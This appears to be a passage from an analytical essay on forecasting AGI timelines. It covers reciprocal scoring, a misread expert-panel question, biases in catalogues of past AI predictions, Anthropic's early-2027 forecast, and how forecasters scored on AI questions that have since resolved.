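The panel's approach is related to reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues want teams to use on long-range questions. In the original version, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), an organiser splits forecasters with good records into two separate groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more for getting closer to it.

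Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. But people could also converge on something easier. In an example from the 2021 paper, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if they all give the same number. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

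Three assumptions rule out the lazy outcomes: at least one forecaster always does the serious work, and the others know it; the prize is large enough to justify the effort; and everyone believes careful research would lead them all to the same answer. The last assumption looks weak for AI timelines, because people who have studied the question for years still disagree by decades.

The paper also has a more general model, in which forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize. Let α be the weight they put on being close to the truth, and π the weight they put on being close to the others' average. If both penalties grow with the square of the distance, their best report is

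(α × their own estimate + π × the average they expect from others) / (α + π).

In the model, everyone's evidence is noisy but unbiased, so forecasters expect the others' average to match their own estimate and do best by reporting that estimate honestly. But someone who expects AGI in 2040, thinks the others will average 2050, and cares four times as much about the prize for matching that average as about the truth does best by reporting 2048. If nobody cares about the truth and everyone expects everyone else to add ten years, adding ten years is the best response, and the error can persist.

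Karger and Monrad's team suggests some protections. When forecasters have good records, people have less reason to expect bias from the others. Forecasters are also less tempted to ignore private evidence when teams are large and share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Anonymity makes collusion harder, and requiring people to contribute visibly to discussions discourages laziness.

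They tested the method in two studies. In the first, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the number of earthquakes on one day. One group competed for prizes by forecasting the facts accurately, and another, the reciprocal group, competed by matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the group judged on facts, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers scored the whole distribution instead of just the middle estimate, the group judged on facts did slightly better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51).

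This is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a panel's forecasts as to match the facts. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing to be accurate, so the reciprocal group had a target tied to real outcomes. If a panel forecast AGI in 2050, its accuracy couldn't be checked for decades.

In the second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated in August 2020 how many people in the US would die from COVID-19 and how each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would change that number. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The combined median was about 280,000 for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021, while the reported totals were nearly 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021.

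Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven (37%) said they sometimes hadn't, though they estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average.

### Why 23% was not the chance of rapid progress

The panel's first wave, in summer 2025, included a question that many readers, and some respondents, misunderstood. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, beats any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. The institute asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. But *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the results, reported this as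 a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compares the mistake of treating a share of votes as a probability to misreading an election forecast. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it isn't 55%.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of rapid progress is 23%, and also thinks that the panel leans towards "rapid", with a 90% chance of choosing that answer if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%. If the panel instead has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the figure is 28%.

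The institute asked for the share of votes, so we also need to know how divided the panel would be. In titotal's example, 49 of the 57 panellists vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 11 do if it isn't. (The post gives the second number as 13, but its results match 11.) The probability-weighted average is about 20 votes, or 35%. This is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be the more likely outcome, 11 votes.

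| What the institute could have asked | Answer from someone who believes 23% |
|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 23% |
| Chance that the panel chooses "rapid", if it errs 10% of the time either way | 28% |
| Chance that the panel chooses "rapid", if it leans that way | 36% |
| Share of votes for "rapid", scored by squared error | 35% |
| Share of votes for "rapid", scored by absolute error | 19% |

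We can also run the example backwards. With the same 49 and 11 votes, an expert who expects 23% of the panel to vote "rapid" believes the chance of rapid progress is only about 6%. The experts may not have believed 6%, though, because they may have had a very different panel in mind. One superforecaster, David Mathers, also admitted answering the wrong question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the scenario descriptions took up more than three pages.

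The institute asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct question impossible to score objectively. Ezra Karger, who works at the institute and led the work on reciprocal scoring, also argues that asking about peers is useful when someone has fixed views. If Bob will call progress "rapid" whatever happens, his prediction of what other experts will say is more informative than his own verdict. But titotal replies that one question can't separate a person's views about AI from their views about the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel chooses "rapid" might be unsure about AI, or might think that the panel votes at random.

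One of the report's authors defended presenting the numbers as probabilities by citing reciprocal scoring. In reciprocal scoring, people predict other people's forecasts of the event, so the result can itself serve as a forecast. But the participants here predicted how a later vote would split, which is a different quantity.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now give 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Karger says the error doesn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. For future surveys, titotal suggests asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then for the chance that it wins the most votes, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if it came true. The answers about votes could be scored,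 and the direct answer would show what experts believe.

The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections, that the choices may have pushed people towards faster forecasts. Even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and there was no option for less progress. The report's author replies that "best matching" covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard, however, considers that scenario close to AGI. If readers disagree this much about the description now, the panellists who vote in 2030 may too.

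The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the worst of this confusion because respondents estimate the probability of a majority, not the size of the vote.

### A single named judge

Another way to settle a question about AGI is to name one person as the judge. One question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts on AI and other risks put it at 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

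This question should be easy to resolve if Bostrom makes a clear statement, and there is no vote share to misread. But the forecasts now depend on one person's standards and willingness to speak. An expert who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, and thinks Bostrom would be 90% likely to affirm it in time, should answer 9%. An expert who gives AGI a 30% chance, but thinks Bostrom would be only 30% likely to affirm it in time, should also answer 9%. Both would get the same score, even though their probabilities for AGI differ by a factor of three.

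## Catalogues of past predictions and the evidence for motivated reasoning

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so another way to judge timeline forecasts is to collect the old ones and see how they did. Such a collection can also test the common suspicion that forecasters engage in motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because it is welcome or useful. Forecasters may have many reasons to prefer one date to another.

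### The 2012 catalogue

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the founding study. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong turned each one into a single date. A range became its midpoint, and a set of expert opinions became the median expert's date. If someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged, since the database had about as many of one as the other. He also had to make judgement calls about phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with its midpoint fifteen years away or an end date thirty years away.

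Armstrong and Sotala also asked whether we should expect experts to be good at this task at all. They drew on psychologists' research into when expert judgement works:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They make decisions about things | They make decisions about behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
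| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective analysis |
| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

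Forecasting human-level AI has only one clear advantage on this list, which is that people expect some errors. Its worst problem is probably the lack of feedback. US firms forecasting their own AI use, by contrast, could compare each forecast with the result before making many more. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares these forecasts with the firms' actual use between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was at first slower than the firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their forecasts.

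AI is also hard to predict because it might require new ideas as well as hard work, which Armstrong and Sotala call "insight" and "grind" respectively. Managers can predict fairly well when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians rarely tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in 2012. Many people in the database expected AI once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. They assumed that grind is enough, often without arguing for it.

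The expert predictions varied enormously, with gaps of fifty years between them being common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two folk theories about why.

*Wired* editor Kevin Kelly formulated the "Maes-Garreau law" in 2007. It holds that experts expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the differences between the two dates were spread evenly over fifty years, an eleven-year window would contain 22% of them by chance, so the predictions show little clustering around the forecasters' expected deaths.

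The other theory is that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added no visible value, and that everyone should be much less certain about dates.

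### The expert column that wasn't

The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 predictions counted as expert were those labelled "expert authority", which described how someone had reached a prediction. The label seems to have covered experts who relied only on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who used a model would therefore count as a non-expert.

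Armstrong and Sotala classified the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert, and they put five people, including Ray Kurzweil, in both groups. They accept that this classification was wrong, so their best-known finding, that expert and non-expert predictions are indistinguishable, doesn't stand.

Armstrong then compared four groups from an edited version of the database:

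| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", but still sees a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others". The preference looks weak among the other AI researchers, since nearly as many of them chose dates more than 75 years away. The groups differ, but we can't infer from this which is more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it soon.

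### Selective publication and dates not yet due

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned-up version of the same database. It removes duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adds some missing entries, which leaves 65 predictions. It also interprets the statements differently, because Armstrong's method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart.

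Their results are further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. If people expected AI at the end of their own lives, older forecasters should have predicted shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was almost zero (−0.017).

They also found that people who made public statements predicted earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. The gap varied between surveys but was around a decade. People may be more likely to publish a prediction if it is exciting or supports a cause. A catalogue of public predictions can therefore be biased towards early dates even if every person in it reasoned honestly.

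The same problem may have affected the field's reputation for early over-optimism. All six pre-1980 predictions in the cleaned database expected AI sooner than the median wait of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares these six with an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Its 63 respondents were apparently more pessimistic than the six and not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys.

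The failed predictions are weak evidence, for a different reason. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so a 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040 couldn't be in that group. This excludes many of the predictions with longer waits. The 15 failed predictions were also among the 95 they supposedly resembled.

The other 80 dates were still in the future in 2012. The median date in the original database is 2030, so about half of the predictions will be due by then. The database still won't provide 95 separate tests, because everyone was predicting roughly the same event. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who said 2030 will be right, whether they reasoned well or guessed.

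Predictions may still really cluster around twenty years away, but habit could explain this as easily as motive. Twenty is a round number and a natural answer for something that seems possible but not close. Forecasters can also honestly keep predicting the same wait if the yearly chance of AGI seems constant to them. If they were mainly protecting their careers, those close to retirement could more safely name nearer dates than younger forecasters. The near-zero correlation between age and predicted wait doesn't fit this well.

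### Motives for early and late dates

Accusations of bias are common in current debates about timelines too. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, the management scholars Hamel and Zanini (2026) include "AGI is arriving by 2027" among the claims that "have cascaded out of Silicon Valley boardrooms". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges that the company's warnings about AI risk have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

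*AI isn’t going to be what you expect* (2025), a post on an economics blog, describes a temptation that affects everyone. Faced with a new technology, people either try to will their ideal version of it into existence or give in to pessimism. Most of the usual motives could favour either early or late dates:

| Motive | Reason to favour early dates | Reason to favour late dates |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and valuation | Investors may pay more for a company that seems close to AGI | A company may want to avoid regulation, and rival fields may want to keep their funding |
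| Urgency | Campaigners want governments to act now | Opponents of regulation want governments to wait |
| Status | An early date can seem bold and well informed | A late date can seem sober, and is less likely to embarrass anyone soon |
| Comfort | AI might cure diseases that the forecaster fears | The forecaster doesn't have to worry yet about losing a job or about catastrophe |
| Career investment | People who changed careers to work on AI want the change to have been worthwhile | People with valuable skills or a ten-year research plan want time to use them |

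Since we can find a motive for almost any forecast, pointing one out doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. But a motive does affect how much we should learn from the forecast. Suppose a company would announce a short timeline 90% of the time if its private evidence supported one, and 60% of the time if it didn't. The announcement is then only 1.5 times as likely if the company has such evidence, so hearing it should raise someone's probability that the evidence exists from 50% to 60%. If the company would make the announcement either way, we should learn nothing from it.

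To distinguish bias from honest disagreement, we would want to know whether people make the same forecasts when they have something to lose. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI companies' predicted dates for AGI with their revenue projections. Anthropic reportedly expected $34.5 billion of revenue in 2027, while Microsoft was making about $250 billion a year. The commenter would expect far more from a company on the verge of AGI. This test is reasonable but not decisive, because companies have reasons to give investors cautious projections, and AGI might not earn much in the year it arrives.

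Bets are another test of whether people believe their own forecasts. A commenter on the forum's post about *AI 2027* offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. People who expect catastrophe or enormous wealth soon after AGI have little reason to accept, as the commenter recognises, so refusing doesn't prove they are insincere.

Comparing people's public and anonymous forecasts would also help detect motivated reasoning, as would checking whether their forecasts change when their financial interests do. If someone's errors on many short-range questions all favoured their employer, that would be stronger evidence of bias than one wrong date.

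### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Anthropic made an unusually specific forecast in March 2025. In a blog post accompanying its AI policy recommendations to the White House, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt tried to work out exactly what this forecast meant and how likely it was to come true.

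"Powerful AI" is Amodei's term. It refers to an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can use a computer as a remote worker would and spend days or weeks on a task by itself. Developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt infers that such an AI could do all or nearly all of the following:

- AI research and development
- the remote work involved in research at most companies or laboratories, in most scientific fields
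- white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will consider the forecast false. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

The probability Anthropic gave is harder to determine. The blog post attributes the forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei wrote there only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In the formal submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post has the strongest wording, which might be a sign of hype or just careless summarising. Greenblatt assumes that Anthropic meant about 50%.

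On that assumption, if powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the result will favour Greenblatt's forecast over Anthropic's by only 0.94 / 0.5, or about 1.9 to 1. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio will be 1.3 to 1. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the result will favour Anthropic's forecast by about 8 to 1 if it meant 50%. A miss alone wouldn't show that Anthropic was biased, because half of all honest 50% forecasts fail.

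Earlier predictions would provide more evidence, but Greenblatt knew of only one, about code. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and might write "essentially all" code within twelve. Greenblatt thinks the 90% forecast failed, although the details are complicated. He also considers the share of code written by AI a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's staff were reporting speedups of only 20% to 40%, even though AI was probably writing most of the code they committed. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies", which is still weaker than "essentially all".

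Greenblatt therefore worked out a set of milestones that Anthropic might accept. He took the timeline from *AI 2027* and compressed it to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027:

| Date | What would need to happen |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast, and usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
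| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually succeeds at tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI arrives |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March 2026. His main evidence was a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that AI's time horizon was growing exponentially. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a given success rate. If the trend continued, by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time and three-hour tasks about 80% of the time. He expected AI to do worse on typical tasks inside AI companies, because METR's tasks are easier to check.

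In early December 2026, Greenblatt's deadline is almost seven months away. AI already proves unsolved theorems, which is part of Amodei's description, and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is about what Greenblatt expected, or slightly better. But no company has announced that AI does nearly all of its research engineering, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

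Progress may be speeding up. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's view that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. This could greatly surprise Greenblatt, who thought that even making engineers ten times as productive might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. But a company can also develop AI faster by using more computing power or hiring more people, so the two figures may not be comparable.

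Amodei's wording has become looser. In June 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, continued for "only a year or two longer". That suggests mid-2027 to mid-2028. By September he was calling for AI companies to slow down. If they do, powerful AI could arrive after the original date even if the technical forecast was sound.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

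Anthropic's employees don't necessarily believe Amodei's date. Greenblatt knew of only two people there with timelines this short, Amodei and the co-founder Jack Clark. But the company's August 2026 survey, which found the divide over Nobel-level discoveries, shows employees expect much faster progress than the public does. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions.

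Sacher and colleagues also found that over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle 80% or more of their current work by 2030.

Money is an obvious possible reason. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November created hundreds of millionaires. Amodei seems to worry about this motive too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in August that Amodei feared people were joining for the wrong reasons, and that job candidates were asked a blunt question about money.

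Employees may also have learned their views from the same person, Amodei. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* account of how he leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". If most of the 1,334 employees formed their expectations this way, their answers provide much less evidence than 1,334 independent answers would.

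Sacher and colleagues favour a third explanation, that staff have had a different experience of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff but only 26% of US adults say it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. The two groups seem to reason similarly about the consequences, because in both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to this difference.

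This doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since people with a stake in AI might also overestimate how much time it saves them. The gap isn't unique to Anthropic either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) reports that AI experts in general and the public differ widely on employment, the economy and healthcare, though many of those experts also have careers that depend on AI.

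A better test would compare employees who use AI equally often but own different amounts of stock. It could also include people outside AI companies who use AI as heavily as Anthropic's staff. If those outsiders gave answers similar to the staff's, experience with AI would be the better explanation. If expectations rose with stock ownership, money would look more important. Asking people before and after they joined would show how much of the gap existed before they arrived.

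### Credit claimed in hindsight

Bias can also affect how people remember old forecasts. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky for implying that he had a good record on AI without having made many forecasts that anyone could score. Jotto999 originally wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" this, but changed the word to "implied" after Kokotajlo objected. Kokotajlo thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but agreed that he didn't have much of a record either.

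Much of the discussion was about a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, over whether a small group could build an AI that rapidly took over the world. The commenters disagreed about who looked better in hindsight:

- Zack M. Davis pointed out that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Large language models seem to have shown the opposite.
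- Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky had been closer to the truth in expecting AGI to be important and to come relatively soon.
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called Hanson's 300-year timeline "crazy". But he thought Yudkowsky looked bad on the debate's main topic, because AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, which made a takeover by nine people seem even less plausible.

Each of them could find some evidence for their view, because the debaters had made many loose claims and few precise ones. Davis admitted that judging whose worldview was "less surprised" differs from checking a forecasting record, and that it is nearly as easy to rationalise a view afterwards as beforehand.

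In a more productive part of the discussion, Oliver Habryka argued that teams of about ten people would keep pushing AI forward, as small teams had at OpenAI. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against his view and said he had already become less confident in it.

The argument about Metaculus shows another way people can claim too much credit. When DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could both chat and play games, the site's forecast for an AI milestone moved much earlier. Yudkowsky criticised the forecasters for not seeing this coming. But one of them, David Johnston, explained that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system, as the question required. He moved his date from 2034 to 2026, largely because Gato removed that doubt. His change is therefore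 weaker evidence than it might seem of how fast he thought AI was improving.

### Safeguards against bias

Modellers can reduce bias by setting a model's parameters without seeing what date they produce, so that they can't adjust the inputs until the answer looks right. *AI 2027* reports that its parameters were mostly set this way. Some bias can remain, because modellers often know which way each parameter will move the date. If an estimate multiplies ten parameters together, shading each of them by 7% in the same direction will nearly double or halve the result. It would be safer for people who haven't seen the model to set the parameters and record their reasons before anyone runs it.

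Armstrong and Sotala suggest several other methods:

- **Hiding the author.** Readers can judge a non-expert's argument without knowing who made it. If they already know, they can ask whether they would find it more convincing from Warren Buffett, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.
- **Using a formula.** Experts can write down their criteria and let a simple model apply them. In fields where experts do badly, this often works better than asking them for an answer.
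- **Changing history.** People can imagine that events had gone slightly differently and ask whether the forecasting model would still work. Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Hanson's prediction of another economic revolution, based on the dates of earlier ones, conflicted with many plausible views about history.

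Publishing the data also helps. Grace could find the mistake about experts only because Armstrong and Sotala had made their spreadsheet public.

Forecasters can also say in advance how they will respond to new evidence. Greenblatt wrote that if, by June 2026, AI was speeding up research engineers about threefold and usually completing multi-week tasks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. If progress was clearly slower than he expected, he would move his forecast later. He also wanted Anthropic to publish its own milestones for 2026, so that both sides could find out sooner if they were wrong.

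## Resolved questions: what short-range accuracy shows about long-range views

Questions that resolve within a few years give forecasters many separate tests, unlike the catalogued predictions of AGI, and researchers have now scored forecasts on several sets of these questions. It is harder to tell whether someone who was right about next year's AI is also more likely to be right about AI in 2040.

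### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the answers to those 38.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probabilities they gave to what happened.

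| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

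If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the likelihood ratio would be about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But improvements in language models probably explain all four results. If the outcomes were one event measured four times, the ratio would be only between 2 and 4 to 1, depending on which row we used.

The experts' advantage didn't extend to climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were more so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount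 was 0.01 million. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would therefore have done well on the AI questions but poorly on the climate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

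However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" can look good for years when the question is about nuclear war, as in Sempere's example of rare catastrophes, but it would have been useless for predicting an Olympiad gold medal.

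### Accuracy and views about 2100

The tournament's organisers also examined whether the most accurate forecasters had different views about humanity's long-term future. They found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

Short-range skill may still be related to long-range views, because luck will hide a real relationship if it explains most of the differences in people's scores. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and some view about 2100 is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill. We should then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is about the smallest that a sample of 169 people could distinguish from zero.

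The 38 questions also covered many subjects, and someone's accuracy about hydrogen prices may have little to do with their judgement about AI. Karger and colleagues described existential risk as a field with "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", and there is little reason to think these questions were good proxies. Still, the result means that nobody can use the tournament's scores to show that either the optimists or the pessimists about 2100 are better forecasters.

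### What forecasters expected of 2025

The website AI Digest ran a more focused survey, in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. It recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The respondents followed AI closely, but they were not a representative sample of AI researchers.

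Epoch AI analysed their forecasts together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
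| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a solution by human experts, so most forecasters correctly expected AI to pass that level within a year. But the FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because the overall median fell between two groups that erred in opposite directions. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%. People who answered before the announcement gave a median about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% too high.

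Epoch AI also describes the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but it wrote this when the result stood at 66.3%. It later corrected the figure to 72.6%, nearly 13 points above the forecast.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suspects two causes, based on explanations from a few dozen people. Some didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

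The revenue forecast was the worst miss. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, and applying that growth to the correct figure gives about $22 billion. The old figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was closer to 4.8 times.

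Forecasters had mixed results predicting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave only a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", but it did. A question about AI's power to persuade people never resolved, because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

### Intervals that were too narrow

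A good median can hide poor calibration, so it helps to ask people for a range as well. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, each with a 90% confidence interval. Before any results were in, Carlini (2025) found that the intervals were too narrow.

One question asked what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers who had no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but the ranges readers gave were so narrow and so different from each other that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. A few readers set their upper limit below 50%, although Carlini thought existing models could probably already beat half the field.

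A surprising event can make most people's intervals miss on a single question, but over many questions, nine out of ten intervals should contain the answer. Carlini saw similar overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who dismissed AI as a fad.

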